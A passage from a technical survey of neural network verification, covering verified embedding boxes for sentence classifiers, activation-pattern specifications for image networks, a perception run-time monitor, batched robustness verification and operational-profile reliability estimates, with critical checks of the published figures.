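The target variants also resemble the ones that define the boxes, because six of the eleven kinds of change used to generate them are the word-level changes used to build the boxes. If the 30 coordinates varied independently, a new variant would have a probability of only $(6/8)^{30}$, or about 0.02 per cent, of falling within the range of seven earlier sentences in every coordinate. Correlated coordinates and overlapping boxes probably explain part of the difference, but the repeated use of the same rules may also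 contribute. For short questions, deleting a random word will often produce a sentence already in the box.

### Training the classifier on the boxes

For the robot questions, training on the boxes raised the share of word-level boxes that Marabou could prove from 11.69 to 45.12 per cent. For the boxes around rephrased medical questions, the share rose from 61.57 to 82.24 per cent. Accuracy on the test questions fell by about one percentage point in each case. α,β-CROWN proved 88.41 per cent of the same medical boxes. Both verifiers are complete, so the difference probably comes from queries that timed out.

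Adding the variants to the training data as ordinary examples didn't have this effect. It lowered the figure for the medical boxes to 38.22 per cent and left the figure for the robot boxes almost unchanged, at 11.30 per cent. A classifier can label every variant correctly and still make mistakes at the points between them, where projected gradient descent searches.

The results only partly support Casadio and colleagues' conclusion that the knowledge of meaning in the boxes plays the key role in this improvement. Training on plain cubes that extend 0.05 each way raised the share of provable word-level boxes to 41.93 per cent, close to the 45.12 per cent from training on the boxes. For the medical questions, training on the boxes did clearly better when the result was checked with Marabou (82.24 against 66.22 per cent), but training on the cubes did slightly better when it was checked with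 ERAN.

Training on the boxes can also make the classifier label too many questions positive. Casadio and colleagues verify only positive regions, because failing to recognise a question about identity or health is a more serious mistake than a false alarm. A classifier that labelled every sentence positive would pass all their verification queries but be useless, so verifiability needs to be considered together with the rate of false alarms.

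This problem appears in the second experiment, which uses more varied rephrasings from the chatbot Vicuna. For the robot questions, training raised the classifier's recall, the share of positive questions it labels correctly, from 91 to 99 per cent. Its precision, the share of questions it labels positive that are positive, fell from 96 to 85 per cent. If the test set has equal numbers of positive and negative questions, false alarms rose from about 4 to 17 per cent of the negatives. With embeddings from a larger language model, precision fell to 63 per cent, which on the same assumption means false alarms for more than half of the negatives.

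Training lowered the medical classifier's precision much less, from 95 to 93 per cent. Marabou verified 73 per cent of its boxes, compared with 22 per cent for the robot questions. One likely reason is that medical questions differ from the others in topic, while a question about the chatbot's identity can differ from a harmless one by a single word.

### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the mismatch between regions of embeddings and the meanings of sentences. Most points in a region don't correspond to any sentence. A verified region can also contain sentences with a different true label, as DeepSafe's regions can, so verifying a region doesn't always prove that the classifier labels every sentence in it correctly.

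This can happen when the language model places sentences with different meanings close together, or when a variant doesn't keep the meaning of the original. For instance, Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?". The rephrased sentence no longer asks whether the chatbot is human, so any box built from both includes a negative sentence.

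To see how common such mistakes are, Casadio and colleagues asked two people to compare 290 variants with their originals. For the robot questions, the annotators judged that 20 and 24 per cent of Vicuna's rephrasings no longer deserved the positive label, compared with 1 and 5 per cent of the changes made by simple rules. For Vicuna's medical rephrasings, the figures were 4 and 0 per cent, although one annotator was unsure about 26 per cent of them. The annotators often disagreed about which variants had kept their label, so these percentages are rough. If a fifth of the rephrasings are wrong and the mistakes are spread at random, a box built from five rephrasings has a 67 per cent chance of including at least one wrong one.

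Casadio and colleagues try to remove bad variants with a filter based on *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The filter discards any variant that scores 0.6 or less against its original. It reduced the average volume of the robot boxes by a factor of almost a million, which in 30 dimensions means sides about a third shorter. The share of these boxes that Marabou proved, with the classifier trained on them, rose from 16 to 22 per cent. However, the filter relies on the same embeddings whose reliability is in doubt, so it keeps any rephrasing that the language model wrongly places close to the original.

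They measure the remaining problem with the *embedding error*. They generate variants of the negative questions and count the verified boxes that contain at least one of them. For the robot questions, the classifier with the most provable boxes had 3 such boxes out of 3,400, or 0.09 per cent. These 3 boxes contained 101 of the 40,270 negative variants. For the medical questions, no classifier had a verified box that contained a negative variant.

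The true error rate for the robot questions is probably higher. The 3,400 includes boxes that Marabou failed to verify, and 3 out of the roughly 740 verified boxes is 0.4 per cent. More importantly, the count covers only variants of negative questions. A rephrasing of a positive question that has lost the original meaning is inside the box from the start, but the embedding error doesn't count it. A box could therefore contain several of the bad rephrasings that the annotators found and still have an embedding error of zero. Having people label a sample of the sentences in each verified box, whatever their origin, would catch both kinds of mistake.

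Some of the errors the measure counts may come from bad labels. The robot data include "are robot you you a" as a negative example because it is ungrammatical, but the rules for making variants turn positive questions into very similar strings.

The harm from a false inclusion depends on what the system does with the label. Casadio and colleagues propose putting a filter in front of a larger chatbot. The filter would send questions it labels positive to a simple program with fixed answers, so a harmless question in a verified box would get an unhelpful fixed answer. If the verified boxes instead marked questions as safe for the chatbot to answer, the same kind of mistake could let a dangerous question through.

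### Questions that people actually ask

In the second experiment, 21.65 per cent of the variants of the robot questions and 70.6 per cent of the variants of the medical ones fall inside verified boxes. These figures exclude unproved boxes, unlike the earlier ones, but they probably don't measure how well the boxes cover unseen sentences. The percentages are taken over 44,013 and 15,530 variants, exactly the numbers of positive variants that Casadio and colleagues generated to build the boxes before filtering. A variant used to build a box is always inside it, so the percentages mostly repeat the shares of boxes proved, which were 21.89 and 73.47 per cent.

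Questions from the test sets would give a better measure because they were held out of training. The paper gives 3,400 boxes for the robot questions, but the number of variants and the total volume of the boxes both fit 2,890, which is 85 per cent of the positive questions. That would leave 510 positive questions for testing. Counting how many of these fall inside a verified box would show whether the proofs cover new wordings or only altered copies of the training questions. Casadio and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy on the test questions but not this count.

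The result might be low for the medical questions, even though their boxes are easier to verify. Casadio and colleagues point out that these questions vary widely in meaning and that many possible ones are in neither the data nor the verified boxes. More variants of a question about a painful knee won't produce a box for a question about mixing painkillers with wine. They suggest collecting a new set of high-risk questions and building the boxes around those.

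Since 2024, the annual verification competition has included a benchmark made with ANTONIO from the same two data sets. Kaulen and colleagues describe it as a response to the lack of agreed benchmarks for text, and Ladner and colleagues list it again for 2026. The competition scores only whether a tool settles each query correctly, regardless of whether the box being checked contains any sentence a person would write.

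## Regions defined by what happens inside the network

The usefulness of a box around a group of sentences depends on how well the language model places similar sentences close together. An image classifier's hidden layers can do the same for similar images, which helps because pixel distance is a poor guide to what an image shows. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, compared every MNIST test image with its nearest neighbour and found that even the closest pair is 0.33 apart under $L_\infty$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

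Changes much smaller than the distance between two images of the same digit can fool a network. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) show a test image of a 1 and the training image nearest to it. A change of 0.2 to the training image can make the network label it 8, and the test image is much further away than that. Any ball around the training image that is large enough to include the test image therefore also includes the adversarial example.

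Two images of a 1 drawn in different positions can be much more alike inside the network than in their pixels. Early layers respond to where the ink is, but later layers need to keep only what separates one digit from another, so both images may turn on almost the same neurons near the output. DeepSafe's label-guided k-means compared pixels, and 40 per cent of its digit clusters held a single image. Grouping images by neuron states can put most images of a digit in one region.

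An *activation pattern* records which neurons are on and which are off for an input. A partial pattern specifies the states of only some neurons. It defines a region containing every input that produces those states.

### Patterns in a four-neuron network

This way of defining regions goes back to Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. Their example network has two inputs and four hidden neurons in two layers:

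$$a=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad b=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),$$
$$c=\max(0,\,0.5a-0.2b),\qquad d=\max(0,\,-0.5a+0.1b).$$

The score for label 1 is $c-d$ and the score for label 2 is $d-c$. For the input (1, −1), the four neurons output 2, 0, 1 and 0. The activation pattern is ⟨1, 0, 1, 0⟩, where 1 means on and 0 means off. Label 1 has the higher score, 1 compared with −1 for label 2.

The partial pattern ⟨1, 0, \*, \*⟩ requires $a$ to be on and $b$ to be off, and leaves $c$ and $d$ free. It admits every input with $x_1>x_2$ and $x_1+x_2\le0$, a wedge that opens downwards from the origin. The wedge contains both (1, −1) and (50, −100), which are far apart. The input (1.1, −1) is only 0.1 from (1, −1), but it is outside the wedge because it turns $b$ on. The value of $b$ is 0 throughout the wedge, so $c=0.5a$ is positive and $d$ is 0. The network therefore gives label 1 to every input that follows the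 pattern.

The pattern needs its conditions on both neurons. Without the condition on $b$, it would include (2, 1.5), which gets label 2. Without the condition on $a$, it would include (−1, 0), where all four neurons are off and the scores tie. Gopinath and colleagues call a pattern *minimal* when none of its conditions can be dropped in this way.

Each specified neuron in the first layer cuts the input space along a straight line. The same holds in deeper layers if the pattern also specifies every neuron that feeds into them, so the region is convex. But a pattern that specifies every neuron in a large network may match little more than the input it came from. Gopinath and colleagues therefore also use patterns that specify neurons in one layer and leave the earlier layers unspecified. The region for such a pattern can consist of many convex pieces.

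A pattern close to the output can be too general to be useful. In the example, $c$ is on only if $b<2.5a$, and $d$ is then always off. The pattern ⟨\*, \*, 1, \*⟩ therefore matches exactly the inputs that the network labels 1. A proof that the network gives label 1 throughout this region is correct but adds no information.

### Learning rules from one layer

For larger networks, Gopinath and colleagues find patterns with a decision tree, which predicts a label through a series of yes/no tests. They run many examples through the network, record the neuron states in one layer, and train the tree to predict the label from those states. Each path through the tree that ends in a single label gives a partial pattern. A verifier can then try to prove that every input that follows the pattern gets that label. If the proof takes too long, held-out data can show how often inputs that follow the pattern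 get that label.

In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) turned the method into a tool that can also use thresholds on the neurons' values. It can learn rules for inputs that the network classifies correctly, so the true labels help shape the regions.

One of its rules for MNIST specifies 15 of the 32 neurons in a layer near the output and predicts that the image is a 2 that the network classifies correctly. The rule makes no mistakes on the training images, but on held-out images its predictions are right only 94.66 per cent of the time and it finds only 18.44 per cent of the correctly classified 2s. A rule for the digit 5 makes no mistakes on held-out images and finds 78.18 per cent of the 5s. However, it uses the final layer, whose ten neurons appear to be the scores for the ten digits, so it mostly repeats the network's answer.

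The tool gives the verifier Marabou a box that spans the training examples matching a rule and limits both pixel and neuron values. Its proofs cover fewer inputs than its rules, because other inputs may follow the rule but lie outside the box. If Marabou can't rule out every wrong label, the tool first restricts the neuron values to those of one example and then restricts the input to that example. This last check has to succeed, because it covers a single input that the network is known to classify correctly. A successful run can therefore produce a proof for a box around hundreds of images or for just one image.

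### One pattern for each digit

Geng and colleagues look for a single pattern, across all the hidden layers, that most images of a digit share. They run the training images of that digit through the network and count how often each neuron is on. A tolerance $\delta$ determines which neurons the pattern specifies. With $\delta=0.99$ and 6,000 images, the pattern requires a neuron to be on if it is on for at least 5,940 of the images, and off if it is on for at most 60. The other neurons can be either on or off.

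Allowing more exceptions by lowering $\delta$ to 0.95 makes the region smaller, because more neurons qualify for the pattern and an input has to match all of them. The tolerance applies to each neuron separately, so a pattern with $\delta=0.99$ can exclude much more than 1 per cent of the images. The following totals sum Geng and colleagues' counts for the ten digits in the MNIST test set, which has 10,000 images.

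| Tolerance $\delta$ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

For the digit 1, with $\delta=0.99$, Marabou proved that

$$x\text{ follows the pattern for 1}\ \Rightarrow\ f_1(x)>f_k(x)\text{ for every }k\ne1.$$

This holds for every possible image, however far it is from the training images. The pattern makes the proof easier because it fixes the states of the neurons it specifies. The verified region contains 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, or 84 per cent. When balls around the training images were small enough to verify, they contained none of the test images. The published proof is only for the digit 1, so the totals for all ten digits are counts of images that match the patterns, not of images in verified regions.

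Geng and colleagues also checked whether an input can follow the patterns of two different digits. They could construct such an input for every pair of digits with $\delta=1$, but proved that none exists for any pair with $\delta=0.99$.

They then combined patterns with ordinary robustness checks. They took seven MNIST images known to have adversarial examples nearby and used Marabou to check only altered images that follow the pattern for the original label. For six of the seven, Marabou proved that the network gives these altered images the original label when each pixel changes by up to 0.3. The adversarial examples still exist, but the check excludes them because they don't follow the pattern. This protects a system only if the system checks the pattern for every input and rejects inputs that don't match.

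For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same approach worked for three of seven images with changes of up to 0.12. Each query covered only one wrong label, and the pattern had a tolerance of 0.90. Geng and colleagues don't say how many test photographs follow that pattern. The number could be small, since fewer than 8 per cent of the MNIST test images follow their digit's pattern at the same tolerance.

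### Leaving more neurons free

Many of the specified neurons turn out to be unnecessary. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) start with a pattern that a verifier has proved, free one neuron and run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free. Otherwise, they restore it. They then repeat the test with the next neuron. The final pattern is minimal in that freeing any one more neuron would break the proof, except for neurons kept because the verifier ran out of time. Trying the neurons in a different order can give a different minimal pattern.

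Freeing a neuron can only enlarge the region. For the digit 0, freeing neurons cut the number specified from 751 to 480, out of 1,024, and raised the share of test images of a 0 that follow the pattern from 71.5 to 98.8 per cent. This took 751 verifier runs. Freeing neurons in random groups took only 33 runs and raised the share to 93 per cent.

Geng and colleagues illustrate the gain on a slice of an ACAS Xu network's input space. Verified boxes around three examples cover 4 per cent of the area where the advisory is "weak left". A pattern learned from the whole area covers 26 per cent of it, and freeing unnecessary neurons raises this to 32 per cent.

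Some of the published digit results need checking. The follow-up reports 70 per cent coverage for the original pattern for 1, compared with 84 per cent in the earlier paper, and doesn't explain the difference. The results for the minimal patterns for 2 and 7 are also identical to those for 0, presumably by mistake.

A larger region is not necessarily better evidence, because its edge depends on the network's own decision boundary, as with Grese and Pasareanu's verified radius. At the extreme, a pattern like ⟨\*, \*, 1, \*⟩ admits every input to which the network gives the pattern's label. To judge the minimal patterns, we would also need to know how many images of other digits follow them, which Geng and colleagues don't report. The network would misclassify every such image, because the proof guarantees that any image following a pattern gets that pattern's label.

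### Bounds on neuron values and a run-time monitor

Activation patterns group images by the network's answer. Some safety requirements instead concern a kind of scene, such as a road that bends right, which nobody can express as limits on pixel values. In the 2020 conference paper *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied a network developed by Audi that uses camera images to suggest a car's next position and direction. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far left when the road bends right.

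Cheng and colleagues begin with training images that people have labelled by whether the road bends right. A small classifier, which we call the bend detector, learns to predict this label from the neuron values in a late layer of the Audi network. Cheng and colleagues also record each neuron's lowest and highest values in that layer over the training images. In their illustration, one neuron ranges from −0.1 to 0.6.

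The verifier then analyses only the last few layers, which makes the method practical for a network with millions of neurons. It searches within the recorded bounds for neuron values that make the bend detector report a right bend while the Audi network suggests steering far left.

Separate bounds for each neuron do not capture how the neurons vary together, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also record the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons.

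Let $v(x)$ be the values in the chosen layer for an image $x$, $S$ the set of values within the recorded bounds, and $h$ the bend detector, which outputs 1 for a right bend. A successful proof establishes that

$$v(x)\in S\ \text{ and }\ h(v(x))=1\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the network doesn't suggest steering far left for }x.$$

While the car is driving, a *run-time monitor* checks whether $v(x)$ is in $S$ and warns if it isn't. A warning means the proof doesn't apply to the current image, but the network's suggestion may still be safe. The monitor only checks a condition of the proof, whereas a run-time guard that used a stored verified region would compare the input with a labelled cluster.

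A silent monitor means that the neuron values are within the bounds, but the bend detector can still be wrong. If the road bends right and the detector misses it, the proof doesn't cover the network's suggestion, and the monitor gives no warning. The image may also be unlike the training images, because each value can be within its bounds even if the combination is new.

Cheng and colleagues first rule out missed bends by assuming that a detector with no mistakes on the training images makes none on any other image. They then drop this assumption and define $\gamma$ as the probability that an image shows a right bend but the detector misses it. They claim a guarantee with probability $1-\gamma$, provided the network's output was safe for every training image with a missed bend. For images within the bounds, the chance of both a right bend and an unsafe suggestion is then at most $\gamma$.

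This probability can make the guarantee sound stronger than it is, because it is calculated over all images, including those of straight roads. Suppose 2 per cent of images show a right bend and the detector misses half of them. Then $\gamma$ is 1 per cent and the guarantee holds with a probability of 99 per cent, but the proof doesn't apply to half of the bends. The miss rate among images that show a bend would be more informative. Cheng and colleagues don't report either figure for their detector.

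They proved that, within the recorded bounds, the network never suggests steering far left when the detector reports a right bend. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead in that case, and suspect the network itself is the main reason. The bounds came from one section of the German A9 motorway, in different weather and lanes, so other roads may trigger more warnings.

For some scenes, the researchers couldn't build a useful detector. Their attempt to detect traffic in adjacent lanes from the late layers did little better than chance. The network may discard this information before those layers because choosing a direction doesn't require it. Using an earlier layer might preserve the information, but the verifier would have to analyse more of the network.

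### Verifying many small balls together

Activation patterns can also save computing time without defining new regions. BaVerLy, a verifier by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, checks local robustness around many images of the same class. It compares the activation patterns of the images at the centres of the balls and groups the images whose patterns differ in the fewest neurons. For example, ⟨1, 0, 1, 0⟩ and ⟨1, 1, 0, 0⟩ differ in two neurons. If a neuron is on for one image and off for another, a joint query has to cover both states, so grouping similar patterns keeps the query smaller.

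BaVerLy analyses each ball separately through the early layers and computes bounds on its neuron values. From a later layer onwards, it checks the whole group in one query. The query allows values within any ball's bounds but not values in the gaps between them. If there is no counterexample, every ball in the group is robust. If there is one, the solver identifies the ball whose bounds contain it. BaVerLy then checks that ball separately through the whole network and continues with the rest of the group. During the run, it adjusts the group size based on which sizes have saved the most time.

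On sets of 100 images, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as MIPVerify, the verifier it builds on, which checks the balls one at a time. The largest speed-up was 4.1 times, which cut the total time from 23.6 hours to 5.75 hours. Only part of the gain comes from comparing activation patterns. When Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen grouped photographs by two standard measures of visual similarity instead, BaVerLy took about 13 per cent longer on average.

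BaVerLy's results don't cover the space between the balls. If two images are 0.33 apart and the ball around each has a radius of 0.03, the balls are 0.27 apart, and the network could give any label in that gap. The results are the same as if BaVerLy had checked each ball separately.

Closing such gaps is much harder. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also tried drawing a single box at the input around each group of images and the space between them. After ten hours, this version had proved at most 2 of 100 balls robust. The normal version settled every correctly classified image in the same set in less than an hour and a half.

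Because BaVerLy uses activation patterns only to organise its work, a misleading pattern can make it slower but can't change what it proves.

### Can a network define its own test?

When an activation pattern defines the region, the choice of which inputs should share a label depends partly on the network under test, so a consistent mistake can look like a rule. In the four-neuron network, suppose the true label in the wedge changes from 1 to 2 when $x_2$ falls below −10, but nobody has collected an example from that part. Every labelled example in the wedge has label 1, and the verifier proves that the network gives label 1 throughout. The proof covers (50, −100), where the network is wrong. A box around the labelled examples would exclude this point because it would stop at the lowest example, whereas the wedge has no lower edge.

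A specification can also come from something other than the network. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives specifications for networks in computer systems from existing algorithms that do the same task. Experts can check these specifications against their own knowledge and use them for other networks. This approach isn't possible for handwritten digits, because no reference algorithm defines what a 7 looks like.

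Held-out labels provide another independent check, as long as people assign them without seeing the network's answers. With $\delta=0.99$, 7,839 MNIST test images follow some digit's pattern, and 24 of them (0.3 per cent) are labelled as a different digit. The DeepSafe experiments don't include this kind of count. The verified pattern for 1 matches 959 test images, all labelled 1. If the test images are representative of future ones, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate among images matching this pattern is below about 0.3 per cent.

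The count of zero may not be right, because Geng and colleagues also show a test image labelled 7 that follows their verified pattern for 1. They argue that this and many similar images are mislabelled, and they may be right, since some of the digits are ambiguous. But if we check only the labels that the network disagrees with, any corrections can only make the network look better. In a fairer check, people would relabel a mixture of images that follow the pattern, including those where the network and the recorded label agree, without seeing either answer.

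Held-out images also test only the parts of a region where they fall. Images that resemble no handwritten digit can match a pattern, but the MNIST test set doesn't include such images. If the training and test images share a misleading feature, the test won't reveal it. For example, if every photograph of a ship in both sets shows water, a network that labels any water as a ship can pass.

An attacker can also look for inputs that an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain. For example, someone could alter a 7, keeping it recognisable as a 7, until it matches the verified pattern for 1. The proof then guarantees that the network labels it 1, and a system that accepts the network's label for every input matching the pattern would accept the wrong answer.

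Geng and colleagues tested their patterns against attacks on VGG-19, a large image network for which they couldn't verify the patterns. They generated 100 adversarial examples for each selected image, and the patterns rejected all of them. But these attacks are designed only to change the network's label. A stronger test would use attacks that aim for both the wrong label and its activation pattern.

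## Weighting small cells by how often inputs fall in them

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate how often a network will fail in use, which a proof about a cluster, a box or an activation pattern doesn't show. They divide the whole input space into small cells, estimate the network's error rate in each cell, and weight it by how often inputs fall there. All the inputs in a cell must share a true label, so the cell size is based on the *separation distance*, the smallest distance between two examples with different labels.

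### How far apart differently labelled images are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the separation distance in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). Distances are in $L_\infty$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The "usual change" is the largest change to a pixel value that robustness experiments on the dataset normally allow.

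| Smallest distance between differently labelled images (results from Yang and colleagues) | Usual change | Two training images | A test and a training image | Two training images, labels assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

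With the real labels, every separation distance is more than twice the usual change, so balls with the usual change as their radius never overlap when they surround two differently labelled images. A network could therefore be robust around every image without contradicting a recorded label.

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few training images. One SVHN image appears twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, which would make the separation distance zero. Yang and colleagues removed both copies and one noisy image, out of 73,257. In Restricted ImageNet they ignored three images that appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two noisy ones. These corrections are reasonable, but the separation distance is a minimum, so a single pair of images determines it, and someone has to decide whether that pair is a labelling mistake or two classes that really are close.

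The minimum distance can only stay the same or fall as a dataset grows, because each new example adds pairs without removing any. The measured distance is therefore an upper limit on the true distance between the classes. The distances between test and training images are larger in all four datasets, but this may only be because there are fewer such pairs (a third as many for MNIST).

Much of the distance also has little to do with classes, because two photographs are nearly always far apart under $L_\infty$, whatever they show. When Yang and colleagues assigned labels at random, the minimum distance fell, but for MNIST and CIFAR-10 it was still more than twice the usual change. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones.

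Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are separated. A class's *support* is the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce for that class. Suppose the supports of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier chooses the class whose support is nearest. An input from class A is at distance 0 from A's support and at least $2r$ from every other support. After a change smaller than $r$, the input is still less than $r$ from A's support and more than $r$ from the others, so the classifier still chooses A.

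Such a classifier is hard to train. With ordinary training, a CIFAR-10 network classified 94 per cent of test images correctly but none of them under attack. The best robust training method in the comparison reached 52 per cent under attack. Networks that Yang and colleagues trained on the test images reached 99.99 per cent, so the architecture wasn't the obstacle. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) stresses the amount of training data instead.

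Neither the measurements nor the proof establishes the true labels between examples. If the nearest A and B are at 0 and 10, the true label could change at 1, 5 or 9. The separation distance means only that no B has been recorded closer to the A.

### Adding up the cells

An *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. Software engineers used such profiles to estimate how often ordinary programs fail long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Zhao and colleagues want the probability $\lambda$ that the network misclassifies the next input drawn from this profile. If $p_i$ is the probability that the input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong, then

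$$\lambda=\sum_i p_i\lambda_i.$$

Suppose there are two cells, and the network gets 0.001 of the inputs wrong in the first and 0.05 in the second. For a user with 90 per cent of inputs in the first cell, the error rate is $0.9\times0.001+0.1\times0.05=0.0059$. For a second user, whose inputs are split evenly between the cells, it is $0.5\times0.001+0.5\times0.05=0.0255$, over four times as high. A measure based on volume, like those for the aircraft networks, would give 0.0255 for both users if the cells were the same size.

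The same reasoning applies to the search for adversarial examples. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers should look for adversarial examples that are likely to occur in use, rather than waste effort on unrealistic or very rare ones.

### A worked case in two dimensions

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to larger problems. Both papers explain the method using a challenge from the engineering company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the two labels could stand for red and green traffic lights.

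Zhao and colleagues first choose cells with sides of 0.004, because differently labelled points in the data are at least 0.004013 apart. This gives a 250 by 250 grid of 62,500 cells, none of which contains recorded points with different labels. If later data put two different labels in one cell, the method counts every answer there as wrong.

The second step estimates how often inputs fall in each cell, using *kernel density estimation*. This method places a smooth bump on every data point and adds up the bumps. Multiplying the height of the sum at a cell's centre by the cell's area gives the cell's probability. The calculation doesn't use labels, so an engineer could use unlabelled records from the system's actual operation.

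In the third step, a program draws random inputs from each cell, runs the network on them and counts the answers that differ from the cell's label. A cell that contains recorded examples takes their label. An empty cell takes the label the network gives most often to random inputs from it.

The last step adds up the products. Each estimate also has a variance $V$, which measures its uncertainty. For the error shares, the variance depends on the number of random inputs. For the probabilities, it comes from repeating the density estimate on resampled copies of the data. If all the estimates are independent, the variance of the total is

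$$V[\lambda]=\sum_i\left(\lambda_i^2\,V[p_i]+p_i^2\,V[\lambda_i]+V[p_i]\,V[\lambda_i]\right),$$

where $p_i$ and $\lambda_i$ now stand for the estimated values. Adding 1.96 times the square root of this variance to the estimate gives an upper bound with 97.5 per cent confidence.

| Two-dimensional data (results from Zhao and colleagues) | Error on test points | Cells weighted equally | Cells weighted by frequency | Upper bound |
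|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse synthetic data | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense synthetic data | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the Siemens data, the classes meet near the middle of the square, where the points are also densest. Most mistakes happen there, so weighting by frequency raises the error rate. The sparse synthetic data are spread more evenly, so the weights make little difference. For the dense data, the separation distance is only 0.002, so the grid needs 250,000 cells.

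### Seven assumptions

Dong and colleagues list the assumptions behind these estimates:

1. There is a distance within which the true label doesn't change, and the data are good enough to estimate it.
2. The dataset follows the operational profile.
3. All the inputs in a cell smaller than this distance share one true label.
4. The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
5. Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
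6. The estimates of the probabilities and error shares are independent.
7. For images, which cover too many cells to check, the main source of uncertainty is the choice of regions to sample.

The third assumption can't hold everywhere if two classes meet without a gap. A boundary that runs from one side of the square to the opposite side passes through at least 250 cells, or 0.4 per cent of the total. That share matters because the estimated error rate for the Siemens network is only 0.49 per cent.

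The fourth assumption matters most in empty cells, where a network that is wrong throughout the cell gets an error share of 0 instead of 1. A similar problem arises when DeepSafe uses labels from the network under test. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong where a network performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label such areas.

The test results suggest that this happens in practice. Zhao and colleagues describe ordinary test accuracy as another estimate of the same error rate, provided the test points follow the operational profile. For the sparse data, the network misclassifies 8 per cent of test points, but the cell method gives an error rate of 0.83 per cent. Empty cells seem a more likely reason for the cell method's lower figures than the one the paper gives, which is that the networks are robust. When the network misclassifies a test point in a cell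 without training examples, the test result includes the error, but the cell method usually treats the network's answer as the right label. The two figures are closest for the dense data, which fits this explanation.

The upper bounds are so close to the estimates because of the sixth assumption. Suppose each of 62,500 cells contributes equally to the total and is estimated with an error of about 10 per cent. If these errors are independent, most of them cancel out and the total is off by about 0.04 per cent, but if they all go in the same direction, it is off by 10 per cent. Errors in neighbouring cells are unlikely to be independent, because each bump in the Siemens density estimate is 0.2 wide, or 50 cells. A few extra data points in one place would therefore raise the probabilities of thousands of cells together.

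The published figures for the Siemens network are also inconsistent. Both papers give the variance as 0.000004, which would put the upper bound at 0.88 per cent. The published bound of 0.49 per cent is right only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

The second assumption often fails because developers collect similar numbers of training examples for each class so that the network learns them all. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data or adding records from similar products and simulations. These methods need no new labels, but someone has to know how the system will be used.

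### Replacing cells with balls around images

A grid of such small cells is impossible for images, so both papers first compress the images. They use a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks, one that reduces an image to a few numbers and one that rebuilds an image from them. An MNIST image becomes 8 numbers and a CIFAR-10 image becomes 16. Zhao and colleagues divide this compressed space into cells and check only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. They rebuild a sample of images from each cell and measure the tested network's error share in a ball of pixel values around each image.

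Dong and colleagues drop the cells and use one ball for each image in the dataset. The radius is 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, slightly less than half of each separation distance. They estimate the density at each compressed image and use it as a weight $w_i$. They then choose $k$ balls at random and calculate

$$\lambda\approx\frac{\sum_{i=1}^k w_i\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^k w_i}.$$

Wrong answers within a ball can be extremely rare, so both papers use *multilevel splitting* instead of simple counting. The program keeps the 10% of its random inputs on which a wrong label comes closest to outscoring the right one, generates new inputs on which it comes at least as close, and repeats. If it takes six stages to reach wrong answers, the network gets about $0.1^6$ of inputs in the ball wrong, or one in a million. Simple counting would need millions of inputs to find even a few wrong answers.

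A verifier could supply an upper bound on the error share instead of an estimate. If it proves that the network is right in 90 per cent of a cell's volume, the error share is at most 10 per cent. Both papers set the error share to the proven proportion, presumably by mistake. The bound would rarely help for images, because a proof that covers 90 per cent of the radius of an MNIST ball covers only about $10^{-36}$ of its volume.

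| Estimated error rates for image networks | Error on test images | Zhao and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 3.65% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | – | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.5% | 23.4% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | – | 9.7% |

*Adversarial training* trains a network on images altered by an attack. The two estimates for the ordinary MNIST network differ by a factor of 77, although both papers report the same training and test errors for it.

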